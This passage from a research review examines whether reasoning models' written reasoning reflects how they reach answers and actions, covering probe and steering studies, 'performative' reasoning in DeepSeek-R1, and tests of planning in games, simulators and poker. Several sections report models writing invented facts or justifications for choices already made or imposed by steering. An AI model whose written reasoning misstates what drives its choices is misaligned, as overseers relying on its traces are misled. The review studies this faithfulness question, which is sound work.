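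Its AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Social judgements | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly on tasks where written reasoning barely improved accuracy. It did much worse on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out those answers as they wrote. Reasoning helped about as much on the sport questions as on logical deduction, yet the AUC there was still 0.91, so an answer can be fairly predictable at the start and still improve as the model writes.

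The probe must have picked up the model's own leaning, including its mistakes, and not just the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 7B was right on 86.4% of the social judgements, so a probe that tracked only the correct answer would reach an AUC of roughly 0.86 if the model's mistakes were spread evenly. The actual AUC was 0.998.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than random pushes did, for every model and task. In one sports example, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and so reached the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing such a falsehood requires intact reasoning, because the model has to pick one that supports its conclusion. That seems right for these cases, but a language-model judge found this pattern in only 47 of 200 sampled flipped answers. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and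 108 were incoherent.

Cox and colleagues also applied the push at every token the model wrote, including the final answer. The push may therefore have changed the last few words directly, without affecting any earlier belief. They suggest stopping it before the answer as a follow-up.

The early answers weren't fixed, either. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. But a misleading chain of thought changed between 52% and 78% of answers on anachronisms, where almost perfect probes indicated that the models had an answer before they wrote.

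With GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. Cox and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the text. The reason may also be partly technical, because GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different tokens through different parts of the network. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left GPT-OSS out of the steering experiments in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they thought it needed another technique.

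### DeepSeek-R1 on easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They used a probe to read the hidden states up to that point. They also forced the model to answer early, as in the interruption tests on text. Finally, they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only the text so far and asked it to name the answer the model had settled on, or reply that it couldn't tell.

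Probes that read a single token performed near chance, so Boppana and colleagues used a probe that learns which tokens matter and takes a weighted average of their hidden states. They trained it on MMLU questions and tested it on 528 others, along with 157 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early in the trace, while the outside reader often couldn't name the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. To quantify the contrast, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast the probe's accuracy rose at each point in the trace, subtracted the rate for the outside reader, and averaged the size of the difference.

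| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near 0 means that the hidden states and the text gain information about the answer at the same pace, as R1's did on the hard questions. GPT-OSS's value for GPQA-Diamond is still about half its value for MMLU, so the split between easy and hard questions is less clear for that model. The measure compares slopes, so it ignores any constant lead. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the outside reader would score 0.

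Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident internally but keeps writing as if it were undecided. When they asked R1 a multiple-choice question about what "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted an answer with over 90% confidence from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times.

"Performative" may be too harsh a word for some of this, since someone who is 90% sure of an answer can sensibly check the alternatives. In another MMLU trace, the question asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe first reached 90% confidence in the answer that is right for Python 2, so stopping there would have been a mistake. The model then wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to the correct answer.

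Such rescues seem uncommon on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

They also checked whether backtracking and "aha" moments are just for show. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. They write in the abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, which is strong wording for a ratio of about two to one. Still, the difference counts against the idea that R1 writes its doubts purely for effect.

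The timing is less clear. On MMLU, R1 wrote reconsiderations twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe as at other times, so the hidden states seemed to change first. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS tended to write reconsiderations before the shift, as one would expect if the text were changing the model's mind. Boppana and colleagues caution that these patterns changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of shift they counted.

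### Counting to the last digit

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that a network can hardly do without writing out its reasoning. In one of them, parity, the model sees a row of digits and has to say whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times. One more occurrence reverses the answer, so a count that stops a digit short is no better than a guess. When the models had to answer without reasoning, they did little better than chance.

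Their probe, Tele-Lens, transforms a hidden state with a small trained layer and passes the result to the network's own output layer. They used it on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The probe gave Qwen3's final answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit and 0.94 after it had counted the last. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.97.

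The question contained the whole row of digits, so the network could in principle have counted further than it had written, but it evidently didn't. A probe that finds nothing is usually weaker evidence than one that finds something, since the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect. Here, though, the models also failed without written reasoning, which supports the probe's null result.

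The hidden states also contained little information about the steps leading to the answer. Even in the model trained on these tasks, Tele-Lens predicted the next couple of tokens fairly well but was steadily less accurate for later ones, except on tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Early hidden states also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly. Parity was an apparent exception only because a longer row of digits takes longer to count. Xu and colleagues call the models' planning "myopic", meaning that hidden states mostly prepare the next step.

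On MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, the probe did find signs of the answer within the first few tokens. These early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped its reasoning altogether, so Xu and colleagues regard them as a vague impression and not a finished plan. Even so, having Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the early reading was confident lowered average accuracy over all the tasks by only 0.03 points. The model skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the parity questions.

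### Why the results differ

The MMLU results seem to conflict, because R1's hidden states contained a nearly complete answer early on while Qwen3-32B's contained only an impression of one. Differences between the probes probably explain part of this. Tele-Lens reads one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that single-token probes fail on long traces. Model size also matters. When Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with smaller models distilled from it, they could read MMLU answers at the start more accurately in larger models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance.

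Otherwise the three studies fit together. If the model can answer a question by recalling a fact or recognising a familiar type of case, it often has the answer before the reasoning starts or soon after. If the question takes several dependent steps, the answer appears as the model writes out those steps. We would expect this from the two-door example.

"Easy" then means easy for a particular model. A stronger model might immediately answer a question that takes R1 several pages, so the newest commercial models may settle early on many questions that smaller models have to work through. Nobody outside the companies can run these probes on the commercial models.

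### When the answer is an action

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied how reasoning models choose between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They tested two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions. Before the first token of reasoning, their probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and question set. This early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

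That's a striking result, but the prompt lists the available tools, and in some cases the list may be empty. A probe could therefore do quite well by detecting that no suitable tool exists, even if the model has not yet decided what to do.

Their steering experiment is more informative. On the When2Call dataset, the strongest push towards calling a tool changed Qwen's choice in 62% of cases where it would otherwise have made no call. The strongest push the other way stopped 49% of its calls. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed nothing.

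In one case the user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool adjusted the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play the song, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language-model judges agreed on how the reasoning had changed in 58 of the cases that flipped to calling a tool, and in 53 of those they found invented facts or user intentions. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning often justifies a choice the model has already made.

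Esakkiraja and colleagues' figures allow another reading. With Qwen's reasoning switched off, the same two pushes changed only 29% and 18% of the choices. Letting the model write made its choices much easier to change, which is odd if the text merely justifies a choice already made. The steering may have changed what the model wrote, and the writing may then have changed the choice. Or the effect of the push may have accumulated, because it was applied to every token and a reasoning model writes many more of them. Pasting the steered reasoning into an unsteered model could separate these explanations.

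Other choices form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a probe on a model that can act or abstain. The probe's AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68 up to three quarters of the way through the reasoning, about what a classifier achieved from the text alone, and 0.976 at the end. *Why2Speak* also notes that a hidden state recorded after the reasoning may contain information copied from it, so a high score at that point is not evidence that the model had an answer before it wrote.

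### Recall or looking ahead

If a model settles on its answer before it writes, and nothing in the text would have changed that answer, the written predictions in that trace probably didn't help determine it. The model may still have used foresight by comparing the outcomes of several actions within its layers before writing, or it may have recalled standard advice. A probe that reads "2" from a noughts-and-crosses position can't distinguish the two.

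If a model settles on its answer late, the text contributed something to that answer. On parity, the text contributed a running count. A model can count without considering possible actions, predicting their outcomes or preferring one outcome to another. So a model could rely heavily on its text, as Qwen3 does on parity, and still be poor at predicting what an action will lead to.

A more relevant experiment would track a probe's prediction of the model's move through a trace like the one in the noughts-and-crosses example. Suppose the probe predicts the corner until the model writes that X can finish at 4 or at 8, and then switches to the side square. That would be the sentence to rewrite. The studies above didn't separate sentences that predict consequences from other sentences in a trace.

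### Choosing the rhyme first

There is good evidence from poetry that at least some networks look a short way ahead without writing anything down. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

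Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found otherwise. They break a network's activity into features, patterns that each tend to represent one concept. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025).

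Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on this result. An internal representation of a future word has to cause the model to write that word later and shape the words in between so that it fits. Claude's representation of "rabbit" meets both requirements, because the model prepared a sentence about hunger that could end in that word. The network had a goal and chose means to it, but the goal was a single word less than a line away, and choosing a rhyme doesn't require predicting how the world will respond.

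The open models that Hanna and Ameisen tested did less of this. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" only if the model is going to write "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters usually chose the right article, while those with 4 and 8 billion often failed, though they had some of the same features. Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even in the large ones it seldom affected the rest of the line.

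Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, provide the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, their probe could predict a couplet's coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. They replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of runs, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the last word of the first line, so they seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word as needed.

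The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 runs each, and the uncertainty runs from 48% to 78%. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a similar split between smaller models from the same families, with steering at the line break working on Gemma 2 9B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. So even a near-perfect probe reading taken before a reasoning model writes its first word needs an intervention to back it up. Qwen3 and Llama can also write decent rhymes without planning them at the line break, so the quality of the result is little help in finding out how the model produced it.

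### How people explain their choices

People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied it could have mattered.

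Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their choices, and instead report whatever would plausibly cause such a choice. As support, they cited cases in which outsiders given only a description of the situation offered much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Language models are trained on human writing, which contains many such explanations, so it isn't surprising that a steered model can produce a fluent reason for a choice the experimenter imposed. The earlier example of the job applicants, where the order of a list led the model to write about experience, resembles the stocking study.

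The shoppers who invented explanations could presumably still plan a route home. Likewise, a model's wrong account of one decision doesn't show that it never uses foresight.

People rationalise too, but that doesn't make a model's account of its reasoning any more reliable. An official who reads the account to find out why the model refused a loan needs the actual cause. The stocking study also dealt with a trivial preference among identical goods, so it is weak evidence of how well people report a long calculation or a plan they have worked through on paper.

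Another difference is that the shoppers explained themselves after they had chosen, when their reasons could no longer affect the choice. A reasoning model writes its reasons before it answers, and they become part of its input. The misleading text overturned most of the answers on anachronisms, so a bad reason can change an answer that seemed settled. A model that starts out rationalising may therefore end up following its own rationalisation.

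## When a model predicts the results of its actions, does it act on the predictions?

A model's written predictions are easiest to compare with its choices in a board game, where both consist of moves. The most thorough comparison so far uses four-in-a-row, played on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, the pieces don't drop to the bottom of a column.

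Chen, Li and colleagues chose this game for *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) partly because there is probably much less about it online than about chess or Go, so a model is less likely to play from memory. Psychologists had also modelled how people play it.

The tournament had 27 entrants, with a few models entered at two levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games, 1,404 in all. The analysis covers the 14 entrants whose full traces were available, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Together, these 14 wrote 9,696 traces.

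### From a trace to a tree

GPT-5 read each trace and turned the moves in it into a search tree. Suppose a model writes that it could play (2,4), meaning row 2 and column 4, and that the opponent might reply at (1,3) or (2,2). It then mentions (0,3) as an alternative without considering any replies. The tree has two candidate moves, with two replies under the first and none under the second. Its breadth, the number of candidate moves, is two. Its depth, the number of moves by both players in the longest line, is also two.

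To check GPT-5's work, a person converted 140 traces into trees by hand. These trees matched GPT-5's exactly in 75% of cases, and the typical mismatch was a single move. GPT-5 found 97% of the candidate moves and 84% of the moves at depth four, so its deep branches are a little less reliable than its shallow ones. However, it added about as many wrong moves as it missed.

The models' average depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, where 1.00 means that the model never wrote down a reply. Earlier research put human players at 4 to 6 moves, with more experienced players looking further ahead. The comparison is rough, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human figure comes from fitting a mathematical model to people's moves rather than from anything they wrote.

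Models with larger trees won more games. When Chen and colleagues used breadth and depth together to predict the win rate, breadth mattered and depth made no detectable difference. They could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth, because there were so few models and the broader searchers also tended to be the deeper ones.

GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium effort, with the same weights. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that search improves play. It is good evidence that longer deliberation improves play, but a longer text contains more of everything, including candidate moves and checks of the board, so the larger trees may not be the cause.

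### Four rules for choosing a move

Chen and colleagues next wrote down four possible rules for how the models got from a tree to a move, and measured how well each rule predicted the moves the models played.

All four rules use the same scoring function, h, which rates a position by looking at the board without considering any further moves. It adds points for the model's pieces near the centre and for its unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts points for the opponent's. Chen and colleagues fitted the size of these points separately for each language model. The rules differ in which positions they score:

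- The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and works backwards. It assumes that each player will choose the best option for themselves at every step.
- The myopic rule scores the position right after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree.
- The discounted rule mixes the two, using a number g between 0 and 1 to set the weight of the deeper moves.
- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move on the board.

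Suppose a model considers two moves. Move 1 leads to a position that looks worth 5, but the opponent has two replies, which leave positions worth 1 or 6. The opponent will choose the reply that leaves 1. Move 2 looks worth 3, and the replies leave 3 or 4, so the opponent will choose the one that leaves 3. Working the opponent's best reply into the value of a move in this way is called value backup. With the discounted rule,

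V(move 1) = (1 − g) × 5 + g × 1 = 5 − 4g

V(move 2) = (1 − g) × 3 + g × 3 = 3

| Rule | Move 1 | Move 2 | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (g = 0) | 5 | 3 | Move 1 |
| Discounted, g = 0.25 | 4 | 3 | Move 1 |
| Discounted, g = 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| Full tree (g = 1) | 1 | 3 | Move 2 |

The no-tree rule also gives these moves 5 and 3, but it might give a higher score to a third square that doesn't appear in the model's text. Each rule picks a move with probability proportional to e^V, where V is the move's score under that rule, so the myopic rule picks move 1 and the full-tree rule picks move 2, each about 88% of the time.

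The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models that Chen and colleagues could fit. They could not fit the 14th, Llama 3.3, because it produced too few usable trees. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of g was close to zero for every model. The earlier research had found that tree search predicted human players' moves better than the myopic rule did.

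The trees were still informative, because every rule that used them did better than the no-tree rule. Knowing which moves a model had considered helped most for models that considered only a few. For those models, choosing which moves to consider seems to be much of the decision.

Chen and colleagues also checked that their method could tell the rules apart. They generated artificial moves from the full-tree rule and from the myopic rule, and the fitting identified the correct rule for 12 of the 13 models.

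### What the fits can miss

The function h might score deep positions badly, which would make the full-tree rule look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general scoring function. The myopic rule still did better for every model, and g was zero for 10 of the 13. For the other three it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, the last for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues call these values small. But in the example above, a g of 0.44 makes the two moves nearly equal, with move 1 worth 3.24 and move 2 worth 3, so deeper moves do appear to have some influence on that model's choices.

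The trees also leave out the models' own judgements. If a model writes that it "can't stop both threats" after a certain reply, the tree keeps the reply but replaces the judgement with a score from h. A model that always followed its own judgements could therefore look myopic if they differed from h. The full-tree rule also assumes that the written replies are the only possible ones, so a model that listed only a favorable reply would get an unreliable score.

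The myopic rule also takes some account of the opponent's next move. The function h can give extra weight to the threats of whoever plays next, which is the opponent once the model has moved. A position in which the opponent has three in an open line then gets a low score. A person would reach the same judgement by thinking "if I play here, they finish the line", so the "myopic" score includes some of what we would ordinarily call looking one move ahead. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

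### Removing paragraphs

The fits show which rule matches the moves, but not whether the written reasoning caused them. Chen and colleagues tested this by editing the traces of three models. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each paragraph with its role, the candidate move it belonged to, and the depth of every move it simulated. They then deleted some paragraphs, ended the reasoning, and had the original model answer immediately. The table gives the share of turns in which the move changed.

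| Text removed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the largest rejected branch | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Final decision and the chosen branch | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, with the chosen branch's shallow paragraphs restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, with paragraphs on the opponent's replies restored as well | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Removing the final decision alone changed at most 2.1% of moves. Deleting the text about the chosen move changed up to 60.2%, while deleting the largest rejected branch changed almost none, so the models relied on the text about the chosen move in many turns. In the remaining turns, they found the same move without that text, presumably from the board or from an earlier passage about threats.

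Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each candidate drives the choice and that the deeper lookahead has a negligible effect. Their method of selecting paragraphs leaves room for another explanation. A paragraph counts as shallow if the only moves it simulates are the model's own candidate moves. Here is an invented branch with three paragraphs:

> What about (1,4)? If I play (1,4), Black has to block at (1,5). Then I play (2,4), and I threaten two lines at once. So (1,4) wins by force.

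The opening question and the closing verdict both count as shallow because they name only (1,4), but the verdict comes from the deep line in the middle. When Chen and colleagues restore the shallow paragraphs, the model reads that (1,4) wins by force and plays it, whether or not it can work out why. Their procedure doesn't exclude such verdicts. It can also restore comparisons such as "(1,4) is better than (0,3)", since these name only the model's own candidate moves.

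The last row of the table restores only paragraphs that name the opponent's replies and nothing else. The middle paragraph names moves by both players, as people normally do when they write out lookahead, so it is never restored. We can therefore learn little about deep lines from the small difference between the last two rows.

The models also had no chance to reason again after the edit, so this test can't show what the deep lines did during the writing, and neither can Garcia's tests on finished solutions. Changing a reply in the middle of the branch and letting the model continue from there could show this. A simpler check would be to restore the shallow paragraphs without the closing verdicts.

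The pruning experiment therefore can't show that deep lines have no effect. The fits are better evidence because they cover 13 models and don't depend on what a model can read from its own conclusions. Based on the fits, written lookahead probably influences these models' choices less than lookahead influences people's. The stronger claim, that the models "fail to act on it", goes beyond the evidence.

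### When ignoring a forecast makes sense

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write deep lines and not use them. The network may be poor at collecting values scattered over a long text. It may have learned to look for obvious threats instead of comparing how the lines end. Ignoring the deep lines may also be the better policy if they are often wrong.

The worked example shows when that would be right. Suppose the model's prediction about the reply to move 1 is correct with probability r. If it is correct, move 1 is worth 1, and if it is wrong, suppose that move 1 is worth the 5 it seemed to be. On average, move 1 is then worth

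(1 − r) × 5 + r × 1 = 5 − 4r

This is the discounted rule with r in place of g. A model should weight its lookahead by how reliable its predictions are, and should prefer move 1 if its prediction is right less than half the time. Errors also build up along a line of predicted moves. If each move is right 80% of the time, a line of three is entirely right 51% of the time and a line of five 33%. Training would encourage the same caution, as in the two-door example.

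For four-in-a-row, though, a weight near zero seems too low. When a player has three in an open line, the other has to block, so some replies are close to certain. A model that reads the board correctly would lose useful information by ignoring them. The models may have misread the board, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

There are signs that models can badly misread the board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a model that learned noughts and crosses through reinforcement learning. In one position, with the squares numbered as before, X holds 3, 4, 5 and 9 and O holds 1, 2 and 8. The model, playing O, writes that it should take 6 because X will then have to play 5 to stop it from winning, but X already holds 5. In another position, the model writes that there are two noughts and one empty square, when the board has one nought and six empty squares.

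*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* notes that the model played an optimal move in both positions, and takes this as a sign that it responds to features of the prompt and does not search. The two positions support this only weakly. In the first, X can win at 6 or 7, so O loses whatever it does and both moves count as optimal. In the second, X holds 2 and 5 and O holds 8, and any of the four corners keeps the draw, so a random move would be optimal two times out of three. The examples do show that a confident plan can describe a board that doesn't exist, and a model with predictions this poor would do better to ignore them.

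### An exact simulator on request

Giving models perfect forecasts tests whether unreliable forecasts are their only problem. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents a simulator to consult before acting. They used four environments from the VAGEN study: Sokoban, FrozenLake, the search for an object in a home, and the robot arm. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exact. At each step, the agent chose between trying an action in the copy and taking it for real.

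They tested nine models that can read images. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model consulted the simulator at least once, and its average success with and without access to the simulator.

| Model | Consulted it | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
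| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better with the simulator. Five of the nine models consulted it in fewer than a third of the tasks, but infrequent use can't be the only problem, because Llama-4-Maverick used it almost every time and its performance dropped the most. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before every real action, average performance fell on all four tasks.

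GPT-5's success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.89 on FrozenLake and from 0.06 to 0.14 on Sokoban, but fell slightly on the search in the home. The usage rates for Sokoban are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 games per model, so the gain there is about five games. The average gain of 0.01 is too small to mean much. It is safer to say that the simulator didn't harm the GPT-5 models than that they had learned to use it.

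Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the cases in which the simulator helped or hurt. When it helped, it mostly improved the agent's plan or its understanding of the situation. When it hurt, the agent often got stuck in loops or kept revising its plan without making progress. Agents that consulted the simulator more often succeeded less often, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a sign of confusion. The agents also tended to test a single idea instead of comparing several. Comparison is necessary for foresight because learning that one move leads to a position worth 3 doesn't help much until you know what the other moves lead to.

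The experiment's step limit may account for part of the harm. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real one does, so an agent that simulates every move could make only about half as many real moves. Some agents may therefore have been right not to simulate, and some of the loss when simulation was compulsory may have come from having fewer real moves.

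Qian and colleagues also tested models on questions about pictures, using a video-generating model as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy hardly changed for any model. The generated images were sometimes faulty, so these results are less informative about whether models use good forecasts.

### Planners that have to use the forecast

Other systems give the agent less freedom to ignore its predictions. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a planner that simulates every candidate action for a fixed number of steps. It discards any action whose predicted results break a safety condition, then picks the remaining action with the best predicted outcome. If no action is left, the planner defers. The forecast determines the choice by design, so a wrong forecast can lead to a wrong choice.

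*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares methods by when they use predictions. Some train an agent to predict future states before its reinforcement learning begins, and then use the agent alone. In others, such as WebDreamer, a world model predicts the change each candidate action would cause when the agent has to act, and a separate evaluator scores the results. In this second group, changing the predicted outcome changes the choice, but the success of these methods doesn't show whether the same is true of a model writing freely.

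*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) lies between these designs and the simulator that Qian and colleagues offered. Its agents work with external tools, such as a program that lists a company's networks. The planner proposes a series of tool calls, a world model predicts what each will return, and the planner revises the series before any call is made. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), this made the tool calls succeed more often and their inputs more accurate on more than twenty tasks. The survey also cites Qian and colleagues' results as a warning that access to a simulator is not enough. The results may differ because MCP-Cosmos has a separate stage for simulating and revising, while Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide at each step whether to simulate.

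### Checking a stated forecast against the action

In poker, an agent's forecast can be a single number, which makes it easy to compare with what the agent does. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and write four labelled lines before each action: their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule they were applying, and their decision. The pot odds are the share of the final pot that a player must pay to stay in. If a player must pay 20 and the pot will then hold 120, the pot odds are 0.167, so staying in is profitable on average if the chance of winning exceeds 0.167.

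The models almost always carried out the decision they had written. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from it in 0.7% of cases and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. Wang got a much higher rate of 26.4% for Haiku with a program that searched the free text for phrases like "should raise". The program often picked the wrong action when the text mentioned more than one, for example when a player wrote that calling was possible but raising was stronger. So some apparent gaps between words and actions may come from how researchers extract the decision from the text.

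Haiku's decisions followed less reliably from its forecasts. In one case, it estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 against odds of 0.167. It restated the rule to raise if the chance exceeds the odds by more than 0.05, but then only called, because the hand was "marginal". Wang found 218 such cases among the 1,928 fully labelled decisions. In all but one or so, Haiku was more cautious than its rule. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, the rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

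This is weak evidence that Haiku ignores its forecasts, because the rule is crude. A good player wouldn't raise every time the estimate is a little above the odds, and the model may have considered something the rule omits, such as the number of opponents. Haiku also acted on what it wrote in most cases. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke its stated rule less often. Such breaks accounted for 8% of its classifiable errors, compared with a third of Haiku's. However, it writes a long chain of thought before the four lines, so it may already have decided by then and written numbers to match.

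Wang's test measures whether the forecast and the decision match. To learn whether the forecast causes the decision, an experimenter would have to change the estimate from 0.42 to 0.10 and see if the model folds.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened on the model's written reasoning in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid, which it saw in full at every step. They took the reasoning the model had written for one decision, kept only the first 10%, 50% or 90%, and placed it after the prompt for a different decision. When they then made the model choose immediately, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched its actual position.

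The model thus followed the borrowed reasoning even when the grid contradicted it. That reasoning probably described the other position, so the model may have been planning sensibly for the wrong position rather than failing to use foresight.

A single sentence was also often enough to change the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues appended a statement that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was above 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. But like Garcia's wrong answer lines, the inserted sentence states a conclusion and doesn't predict anything.

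Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. The model reported this in answer to a separate question about the same grid, not in the reasoning that led to the move, so it may not have considered whether the direction was blocked when it chose. With three cases and no rate, it's hard to say how common this is.

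During the reasoning, the model's preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. Across 682 such changes, the model's answers about its current situation switched between right and wrong only 14 times. That seems to count against the idea that better information drives the choices. But these questions concerned the present state of the grid, and a planner can change its preferred action after looking further along a path without learning anything new about its current position.

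The same gap between prediction and action exists when models don't reason in writing. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play simple games repeatedly against an opponent with fixed habits, and told them to reply with one letter. A probe could predict the opponent's likely play from the models' hidden states. If the models had chosen the best reply to that prediction, they would have earned more in about 95% of games. They would also have done better by acting on their own stated predictions.

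Sobotka and colleagues then put the prediction from the hidden states into the prompt. The models' choices changed considerably, but their earnings didn't consistently improve. A prediction in the text may therefore influence a model's choice without the model working out what the prediction implies. An experimenter who only checks whether the choice changes would miss this.

### Better forecasts, similar actions

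If an agent acts on its predictions, training it to predict better should improve its actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning on predicting how environments respond, the share of correct predictions in a model's reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the model also did better on its tasks.

One example in *Qwen-AgentWorld* looks very much like foresight. The task was to fix a mail server running Postfix. The trained model predicted that changing the routing settings would not be enough, because Postfix rejects unknown recipients before it checks the routing, so it changed the list of recipients. The untrained model got the order backwards and ran out of time. *Qwen-AgentWorld* calls the figures direct evidence that the gains come from predicting before acting, but both improvements could also be separate effects of the same training.

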